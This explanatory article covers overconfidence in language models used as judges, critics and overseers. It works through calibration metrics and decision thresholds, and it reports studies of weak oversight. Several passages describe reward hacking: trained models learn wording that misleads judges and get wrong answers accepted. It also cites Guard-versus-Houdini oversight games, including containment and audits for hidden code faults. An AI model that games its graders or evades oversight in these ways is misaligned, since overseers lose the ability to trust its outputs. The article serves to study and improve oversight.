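# Overconfidence in language models that act as critics and overseers

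## What does it mean for a critic or overseer to be overconfident?

People are overconfident when they are more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies. Psychologists have measured this for decades, and the same measurement works on language models, which can give a probability for each answer when asked. If a model gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being correct and 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

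Overconfidence matters more when a model's output decides what happens to other work. Companies and researchers now use language models to grade other models' answers, look for bugs in code, and approve or block automated actions, mostly because there is far too much material for people to read. They would like the model to indicate which verdicts deserve a second look. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the arrangement many have in mind, in which the system accepts high-confidence verdicts automatically and flags the rest for a person. This saves labour only if the confidence tracks how often the verdicts are right.

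### The roles, and what each is confident about

A judge grades or compares the outputs of other models. For example, it might pick the better of two chatbots' answers to a question about income tax. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its pick being correct.

A critic looks for faults in a piece of work and describes them. It might read a change to a program and report that the program will crash when a customer leaves the address field empty. Its confidence is in the fault being real or, if it reports nothing, in the work being sound.

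An overseer uses its verdict to accept an action, block it or refer it to a person. For example, when an automated assistant is about to issue a refund, the overseer decides whether the refund goes through. An overseer's confidence, like a judge's, is about its verdict on someone else's work. But a critic, judge or overseer can also be given work it produced itself, and its confidence is then about its own output.

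A debater argues one side of a question, such as whether to ban cars in a city centre, against an opponent. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After every round, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Winning is different from being right, since a weak case can beat a weaker opponent. But only one side can win, so the two ratings should add up to about 100. If one debater gives itself 75 and the other gives itself 70, the total is 45 points too high and the pair is overconfident by 22.5 points on average, whoever wins. This measures the pair's overconfidence without an answer key, although the sum alone can't show which debater is overconfident.

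An autonomous agent carries out a task over many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the task succeeding or having succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tests these estimates on 100 programming tasks. The estimating agents can read files but not change them, so they cannot see the test results.

A researcher can measure a judge or overseer's confidence that *the answer* is correct, or its confidence that *its verdict* is correct. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured confidence in the answer. They used 2,000 question-and-answer pairs, half of them deliberately false, and compared the models' mean confidence with the share of true answers. If mean confidence is higher than that share, the judge leans towards accepting answers. But this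 comparison can miss excess certainty. Suppose half the answers are true, and a judge assigns a 0.95 probability of being correct to half of all answers and 0.05 to the other half, and is right about 70% of the answers in each half. Its mean confidence is 0.5, which matches the share of true answers. But a 0.05 probability that an answer is right is a 0.95 probability that it is wrong, so the judge is 0.95 confident in every verdict and gets 70% of them right. Measured on verdicts, it is overconfident by 0.25.

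### How to get a number out of a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it to give a probability along with its verdict, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are not public. For that reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Confidence Bench* to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the stated probability is generated text like the rest of the response, and they caution that it may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request.

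Stated confidence is also coarse. On a test about life expectancy, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of ordinary chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for models marketed as reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% carried a confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

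Another way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by computing, at each step, a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If a judge must reply A or B, its raw scores for those two tokens, *a* and *b*, convert to a probability:

p(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The confidence is the larger of p(A) and p(B). Scores of 2 and 0 give about 0.88. The method needs access that many providers withhold, and it is less reliable when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues had planned to score token probabilities against correctness but found that written reasoning biased them. Once the model has named C as the answer in its reasoning, C is almost certain to be the next token, even if the argument for it was weak. This seriously restricts the method, since step-by-step reasoning is now routine.

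The remaining option is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the verdicts. Tian and colleagues ran each comparison ten times with some randomness, took the majority verdict, and used its share of the votes as the confidence, so seven votes out of ten gave 0.7. This takes ten times as many model calls, and it measures consistency, not correctness. A judge with a steady bias toward longer answers can return the same wrong verdict ten times and get a confidence of 1.0.

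*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format and could estimate, with some success, whether an answer they had just proposed was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. These models did this well on familiar kinds of task but did not stay well calibrated on new ones.

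### Calibration and how to score it

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p it uses, a fraction p of the verdicts it gives at that level are correct. For example, seven in ten of its verdicts at 0.7 should be correct.

For the scores, let cᵢ be the confidence in case i, let yᵢ be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let N be the number of cases. Overconfidence is the plain difference of averages:

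overconfidence = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Overconfidence can be measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, so a negative result means underconfidence. Across their question sets, Michael and colleagues report mean confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, a gap of nine points. Because this gap is an average, overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. They found that the same models were overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones.

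Expected calibration error (ECE) stops some of that cancelling. The researcher sorts cases into groups of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap within each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of cases in its group:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in group k. The absolute value removes the sign, so a high ECE can come from overconfidence or underconfidence, and many researchers also report the signed difference. Researchers also choose how to group the cases. Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals plus a separate group for confidence of exactly 1, while Kadavath and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each group. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that such choices can change which method scores best. ECE also depends on how confidence is elicited.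 GPT-4o, one of the judges that Tian and colleagues tested, had an ECE of about 39 points with stated numbers, 45 with token probabilities and 47 with repeated votes.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The main advantage of the Brier score is that a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If a verdict has a true chance q of being right and the model states c, the expected score is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The q(1 − q) term doesn't depend on what the model states, so Brier scores from an easy test and a hard one are not directly comparable. For reference, a model that guessed blindly on four-option questions and stated 25%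 confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse than that.

None of these definitions requires confidence to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. That property is called discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, subtracting 0.3 from all of them leaves it unchanged.

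### Ten verdicts, worked through

Suppose a critic reviews ten pieces of code, reports 0.9 confidence in each verdict, and gets six right. Its accuracy is 0.6, so its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the six right verdicts and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the four wrong ones. These add up to 3.3, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.33.

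If the critic instead states 0.6 every time, the gap falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. The critic is then perfectly calibrated by the definition above, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which four verdicts to recheck, because all ten carry the same number. Here are those two cases with two more, in which the confidence varies between verdicts.

| Confidence on the six right verdicts | Confidence on the four wrong verdicts | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
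|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1 |

The critic that states 0.9 and 0.8 has the worst ECE in the table, yet a person who rechecks everything below 0.85 would catch all four mistakes. But they would need to see some cases with known answers before they could choose that threshold, because 0.8 looks fairly safe at face value. The critic that states 0.6 throughout has an ECE of zero but is useless for choosing what to recheck. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always produces an ECE of zero.

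The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a critic's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In a standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Murphy in 1973, the score equals a calibration penalty, minus a separation term, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. With six verdicts right out of ten, the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The critic at a constant 0.9 has a calibration penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 and a separation term of zero, so its score is 0.33. The critic that states 0.8 when right and 0.3 when wrong has a penalty of 0.06 and a separation term of 0.24, so its score is 0.06. A single Brier score can't show whether a model did badly because its numbers were inflated or because they were uninformative, and these problems need different remedies. Lowering every number helps with inflation, but it doesn't make confidence more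 informative when a critic is equally confident on good work and bad.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that research on people has called "overconfidence". In its quiz example, a student who thinks he got five questions out of ten right, but got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who guesses that her score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, has overplaced herself relative to others. The third error, overprecision, is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

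The three kinds of overconfidence map fairly naturally, though not perfectly, onto the roles. Overestimation is mainly the agent's problem, since its confidence is a forecast of its own performance, but it also arises when a model reviews its own work. Overplacement applies to the debater, which has to outdo an opponent. It arguably also applies to an overseer choosing between deciding a case and passing it on, because the overseer is implicitly comparing itself with the person who would take over. Overprecision naturally describes a judge, critic or overseer that is too sure about somebody else's work, since its belief is about that work and only indirectly involves its own performance.

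Most tests can't separate overestimation from overprecision because they measure confidence in one answer at a time. Being too sure that a single answer is right is the same as overrating one's chance of having got it right. Moore and Healy made this complaint about studies of people, and Michael and colleagues concede that it applies to their own study of models. Asking about a batch of answers can separate the two. For example, a judge could grade 100 answers and then give a range for how many of its grades are correct. If it is nearly certain that the number is between 60 and 65, but the true number is 80, it has both underestimated itself and been overprecise.

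The distinction matters because one of these errors can increase while another decreases. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own performance but underplace themselves relative to others, and that on easy tasks they do the reverse. They attribute this to people having imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so that both estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially the estimate of others. After a surprisingly hard quiz, a person's guess at their own score is too high and their guess at other people's is higher still. In one experiment they cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three errors.

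Language models may not follow the same pattern, and researchers have only begun to test the three errors separately. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (2025) studies overprecision on its own and reports that letting models refine their answers did not improve precision in most cases. For overplacement, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapts Moore and Healy's experiments by having a model answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and comparing the miscalibration under these personas with the model's own. This comparison is a little artificial because the "other person" is the same model under a different instruction, whereas in a debate the model faces a real opponent.

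## How does inflated confidence lead to wrong decisions, and why is it worse against an adversary?

An overseer has to turn a probability into a decision. Suppose that accepting good work brings a benefit B, accepting bad work brings a loss L, and blocking brings neither. If the work has probability p of being good, accepting it is worth, on average,

pB − (1 − p)L

This is zero or more when p is at least L/(B + L). An overseer therefore gets the best average result by accepting when p is at or above that threshold and blocking when p is below it.

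For example, suppose accepting a correct change to a program gains 1 point and accepting a faulty one loses 9, which puts the threshold for acceptance at 0.9. A critic reports 0.92 confidence in a change that has only a 0.6 chance of being correct. An overseer using the critic's figure would calculate an expected value of 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9 = +0.2 for accepting the change, but the actual expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0.

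The difference between those two results, 3.2, is the overconfidence (0.32) multiplied by B + L, so the same inflation does more harm as the stakes rise. But inflation changes the decision only if it raises the estimate above the threshold. If the loss from a faulty change were 1 instead of 9, the threshold would be 0.5, and accepting would be correct at 0.6 as well as at 0.92. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous where mistakes are most harmful, because the thresholds there are high and an accurate estimate would often fall below them. Underconfidence also causes mistakes, but wrongly blocking work loses at most B on average, while wrongly accepting it can lose nearly L.

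### Doubts that never reach a person

Often the overseer can also refer a case to a person. Suppose 100 changes arrive, of which 80 each have a 0.98 chance of being correct and 20 each have a 0.6 chance. A reviewer costs 0.25 per change and, to keep things simple, always decides correctly. With the same benefit and loss as before, the totals are:

| What the overseer does | Total value |
|---|---|
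| Accepts all 100 | 4 |
| Refers 20 at random and accepts the rest | 16 |
| Blocks the 20 doubtful changes and accepts the rest | 64 |
| Refers the 20 doubtful changes and accepts the rest | 71 |

A critic that assigns 0.92 confidence to every change gives the overseer the worst of these totals, because no change falls below 0.9 and so none goes to the reviewer. Yet 90.4% of the changes are correct, so the critic is overconfident by less than two points on average. It would score very well on a calibration test, because the 80 changes it slightly underrates offset the 20 it badly overrates.

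The comparison with random referral also has some experimental support. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between answers and scores new ones. Reward models are fast but unreliable on unfamiliar material, so they sent the pairs of answers with uncertain scores to a slower, stronger judge. On standard tests, this clearly beat sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The gain depends on the reward model's uncertainty being visible, and it is lost if the model is overconfident.

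### The same critic on a harder batch

A critic's calibration always depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a critic gives its top rating to 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If its developers test it on 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions, it gives the top rating to 475 correct ones and 50 wrong ones. About 90% of the top-rated solutions are correct, so a stated confidence of 0.9 is well calibrated for this mix.

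Now the same critic reviews 1,000 attempts at a difficult task, of which only 100 are right. It gives the top rating to 95 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so 51% of the top-rated attempts are right. In general, if a share b of candidates is right, and the critic gives its top rating to a share s of right candidates and a share f of wrong ones, then

share of top-rated candidates that are right = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

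The critic has not changed and still reports 0.9 confidence, but that is now 39 points too high. At this base rate, 90% of its top-rated attempts would be right only if it gave the top rating to at most about 1.2% of wrong attempts.

The overseer does worse if wrong attempts become more convincing. If the critic gives its top rating to 30% of them instead of 10%, then 270 wrong attempts join the 95 right ones, and the share that is right falls to 26%. The critic's stated confidence stays at 0.9, so the overseer still expects to break even by accepting top-rated attempts. With the benefit of 1 and loss of 9 used above, it instead loses an average of 6.4 on each one it accepts.

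That rate can rise even without a malicious opponent. If a program resubmits work until something passes, and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, then on a problem the program can't solve, a wrong answer will pass within three attempts 27% of the time and within ten attempts 65% of the time. Training against the critic also raises the rate, but more gradually. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are scored, and the model shifts towards the kinds of answer that scored well. A wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so the model learns to produce more of both. An opponent who deliberately looks for work that will pass raises the rate faster.

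A critic's good average calibration on ordinary cases is weak evidence of its calibration on cases that a person or process has selected to pass. The test set contains wrong answers about as often as they naturally occur, but selection favors the errors this particular critic misses, so they make up a larger share of the answers it accepts.

### Selection favours errors

Even harmless-looking noise becomes a problem under selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of this. Let a grader's score be the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score x is

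x × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The noise averages to zero across all answers, but the grader overrates the top-scoring ones, and the error grows with the score.

The more candidates a grader chooses from, the more it tends to overrate its top choice, though the effect grows slowly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how far a grader overrates the candidate it scores highest out of K. If the grader's errors have variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating is at most √(2v log K), plus any constant bias the grader has on that question. With v = 1, the bound without that bias is about 2.1 for ten candidates and 3.7 for a thousand.

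In the simple noise model, picking a higher-scoring answer is still worthwhile because expected quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues found that in practice it stops rising. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models, either by generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning. With both methods, the score from the large model rose at first and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

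For best-of-n, the large model's score followed the curve R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The curve was chosen using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, did better.

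Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much real improvement a given amount of training data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is now the divergence the optimizer may spend. Once K passes log M, more optimization can't bring a larger real gain and may bring a loss. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula closely fit their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the scores treated as true. The scores in the 2022 experiments also came from a model, so neither set of experiments directly measures what people would think of the answers.

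### Training against a language-model judge

Mathematics avoids that difficulty because its answers can be checked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less. Adding an opposing critic reduced the problem. They point out that, without an answer key, nobody could have known when to stop training, and the tasks that need a judge are the ones without an answer key.

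*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports how often judges accepted wrong answers from small models, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, that were learning to solve school-level word problems. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, a judge of 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of wrong answers at the start and 47% later in training. A judge of 3 billion parameters accepted 27% at the start and 86% later.

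On a separate set of test problems, the share of the model's answers that the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of all answers that were right fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, only 58% of the answers it accepted would have been right at the start, and 27% at the end. The wrong answers it accepted were mostly fluent, ordinary-looking solutions with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. These results come from a single-author preprint about one task, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to stronger judges.

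A judge's results on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it holds up when models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger "gold-standard" judge. Some of the judges reasoned in writing before scoring and others did not. After this training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold standard on a fixed test. But models trained against the non-reasoning judges earned rising rewards while their gold-standard scores fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high gold-standard scores too, by learning to write answers that misled both those judges and the gold-standard judge. One of these, a small model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that uses a different model, GPT-4.1, as judge.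 The researchers discovered the trick by reading the outputs, since the scores looked fine.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that drifted towards wording the judge favoured, although nothing in the set-up directed it to. Using that wording raised its score more easily than doing the task precisely. The developers also revised a code-quality judge's prompt over six rounds, testing it on 54 expert-labelled code repositories. Stricter instructions hardly helped. Making the judge write its reasons before its score did help, but it still matched the expert's score exactly only about 52% of the time.

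### Oversight as a contest

If an overseer's error rate depends on who is trying to get past it, then a single accuracy figure for the overseer is incomplete. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, the latter usually being a more capable model that tries to defeat the oversight. They borrow the Elo system from chess, in which each player has a rating and the difference in ratings predicts the result:

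probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

When the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins 50% of the time. Every 400 points the Houdini gains divides the Guard's odds of winning by ten. So a Guard that wins 90% of the time against one Houdini, at odds of 9 to 1, would win about 47% of the time against a Houdini rated 400 points higher. If the Guard learned its confidence from the weaker Houdini, its stated confidence would still be 0.9.

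A model's rating in a particular game depends on its general ability, measured here by ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. The relationship is modelled as a line that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability a model can't play the game at all, and above some higher level extra ability makes no difference. In between, the slope is how much a side's game rating rises as its general ability increases. When a Guard audits code for hidden faults, for example, the Houdini's slope is steeper, so the Guard falls behind as both improve. When the Guard judges a debate, more capable Guards do better, and more capable debaters don't become harder to judge.

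They then estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers where that helps.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5% |
| Auditing code for hidden faults | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

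The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked sides at random would score 50%. All four figures are extrapolations from fitted lines in simplified games, with models that were playing a part, so it would be a mistake to read them as forecasts for real systems. In the code game, the more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because they were better at hiding faults.

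It is also unclear whether the gap in ability between judge and model matters most. In Wang's comparison of twelve judge-model pairs, a 3-billion-parameter judge overseeing a 0.5-billion-parameter model had a larger advantage in ability than a 7-billion judge overseeing a 1.5-billion model, but it reached a high rate of false acceptance 3.5 times sooner. Within each model family, larger judges held up better, and judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong ones later. But twelve pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the gap, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model it judged.

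### Do penalties for uncertainty help?

A natural precaution is to lower an answer's score when the grader is unsure of it, using score − λ × uncertainty, where λ sets how cautious to be. But this uncertainty is hard to estimate. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that an ordinary reward model outputs a single score, with no principled measure of uncertainty. An overconfident judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute, because it is likely to be high on the answers that most need marking down.

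Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can be trusted to grade, so the method lowers its score. They trained the network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other sets, picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

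| Test | Reward model, best at any number of answers | Reward model, 512 answers | Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (other reasoning tasks) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On familiar problems, the penalty removed nearly all of the damage. On the reasoning tasks, it recovered a good deal of the lost accuracy, but accuracy was still well below its peak. On both unfamiliar tests, combining the reward model with typicality gave worse results than ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer (last column).

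Another approach uses several graders and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Suppose three graders give an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.7. A cautious overseer might instead take the lowest score, 0.3, or subtract the standard deviation from the average, which gives about 0.42. Hahami and colleagues show that these rules are all versions or approximations of one formula. But if all three graders wrongly give 0.9, every rule returns 0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error all the graders share cannot be detected from their scores alone, however many graders there are. Detecting it requires an outside check, such as running the code, or extra assumptions about how the graders err.

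*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later continued learning from their own new answers. Gao and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its original behaviour and found that this worked much like stopping training early. For a given amount of movement, the penalty didn't improve the true score. Penalties seem useful when the grader scores familiar material, but they are a weak defence against answers chosen because the grader gets them wrong.

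### When overconfidence is harmless

Inflated confidence does no damage if the decision depends only on which candidate ranks first. If a judge rates four answers at 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95 when their real chances of being right are 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it still picks the best one. For the same reason, scaling down the scores can't fix a bad ranking. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models' scores after the experiments and noted that this had no effect on best-of-n, where the over-optimization came from ranking answers in the wrong order.

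A judge's scores can correlate reasonably well with reference scores even when the judge is poor at picking the best answer to a prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the correlation came from recognizing that some prompts had better answers overall, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking it directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

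Overconfidence is also harmless if people set the threshold from observed error rates. Suppose an overseer's developers check a few hundred past verdicts and find that those stated at 0.97 or above were right 93% of the time, while those between 0.90 and 0.97 were right 65% of the time. If they need 90% accuracy, they can set the cutoff at 0.97 without treating the stated number as a probability. This works as long as verdicts at each confidence level stay about as accurate as they were in the sample.

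Calibrating a judge in advance may not be enough against an adversary. Before training began, Wang fitted the judges' scores to observed correctness and used measured results to set each threshold so that 80% of right answers would pass. The judges still ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers in the best case and nearly all of them in the worst, because the model producing the answers had learned what they would accept. The developers of such a system would have to keep remeasuring the error rates on new answers for as long as the model goes on learning.

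## How overconfident are models when they judge other models' answers?

Tian and colleagues made the most direct measurement by having 14 models judge 350 pairs of answers from *JudgeBench*. To build that benchmark, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding several times each. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, and right and wrong answers are on average almost the same length, so a judge can't do well just by preferring a certain style or longer answers.

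The table shows a strong, a middling and a weak judge. Each cell gives accuracy in percent and then ECE in points.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Repeated votes | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 / 12.1 | 85.4 / 7.2 | 78.3 / 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 / 39.3 | 49.7 / 47.1 | 50.9 / 45.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 / 74.2 | 19.4 / 68.9 | 23.4 / 64.6 |

Repeated votes gave a higher ECE than stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 64.3% of the time with either method, but its ECE was 18 points with stated confidence and 35 with votes. The ECE was higher with votes because its ten votes nearly always agreed, even when they were wrong. Token probabilities were available for only eight of the models.

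Confidence apparently varied much less between judges than accuracy did. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE gives an upper limit on a judge's mean confidence. When judges stated their confidence as a number, that limit was 89% for DeepSeek-R1, 89% for GPT-4o and 95% for Mistral-Nemo. It was between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 judges, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 77%. The reported Brier scores for GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo are roughly what they would be if each judge's confidence were always at its limit, so the limits are probably close to the real averages.

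Tian and colleagues also report accuracy for verdicts whose stated confidence was within ten points of 0% or 100%. Nearly all of these were presumably near 100%, since a judge that gave its own pick a 5% chance should have picked the other answer. These verdicts made up 89% of Mistral-Nemo's total, and only 20% of them were right. For GPT-4.1, they made up 38%, and 83% were right. For the two strongest judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, they made up about two-thirds, and around 90% were right. (Two of the paper's tables disagree about which figures belong to which of these two judges, but the figures are similar.) Automatically accepting very confident verdicts would therefore have worked fairly well with the best judges but very badly with the worst.

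### Scores below a coin flip

Mistral-Nemo's 20.3% accuracy is strangely low for a choice between two answers. It got 71 of 350 pairs right, whereas random guessing would get about 175 right and almost never fewer than 140. Either the model systematically picks the wrong answer, or the scoring is stricter than it looks.

Tan and colleagues score judges harshly. They show each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and treat the verdict as wrong if the judge changes its pick or calls a tie both times. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. In their tests, the small model Mistral-7B picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%.

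Tian and colleagues don't say how they handled the order of the answers. Their prompt forces a choice, so ties can't explain the low scores. But GPT-4o's accuracy in their token-probability test was 50.86%, the same as Tan and colleagues report for it with a simple prompt. This suggests that both teams used the same scoring, though the match could be a coincidence.

If they did, the scoring accounts for part of the measured overconfidence. Suppose a judge picks the right answer both times on a share r of pairs and changes its pick on a share d. Its score is r, but the accuracy of a single verdict is

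r + d/2

because one of the two verdicts on each changed pair is right. The stated confidence is about a single verdict, so the strict rule adds d/2 to the measured overconfidence. For example, one of the judges that Tan and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 53.4% and changed its pick on 18.9% of pairs. Its single verdicts were therefore right 62.9% of the time.

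Tian and colleagues don't report how often their judges changed their picks, but we can calculate the rule's largest possible effect by assuming the judges did so on every pair scored as wrong.

| Judge | Mean stated confidence (upper limit) | Overconfidence as scored | Single-verdict accuracy in the extreme case | Overconfidence in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 88.9 | 12.1 | 88.4 | 0.5 |
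| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 39.3 | 74.9 | 14.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 94.5 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 34.4 |

The real figures are probably somewhere between the two overconfidence columns. If Mistral-Nemo was effectively guessing, its single verdicts were right half the time and it was overconfident by about 44 points. The scoring rule would then account for the other 30. The weak judge is badly overconfident however the figures are read, and GPT-4o is clearly overconfident too. The evidence that the strong judge is overconfident is much less firm.

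Even strong judges can pick a different answer when the order of the answers changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Penalizing this is reasonable, because a verdict that depends on the order of the answers is weak evidence of their quality. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) instead treats a changed pick as a tie and gives each answer half a point. On JudgeBench, that rule would give a coin-flipping judge 50%, and the score would measure the same thing as a judge's stated confidence in a single verdict.

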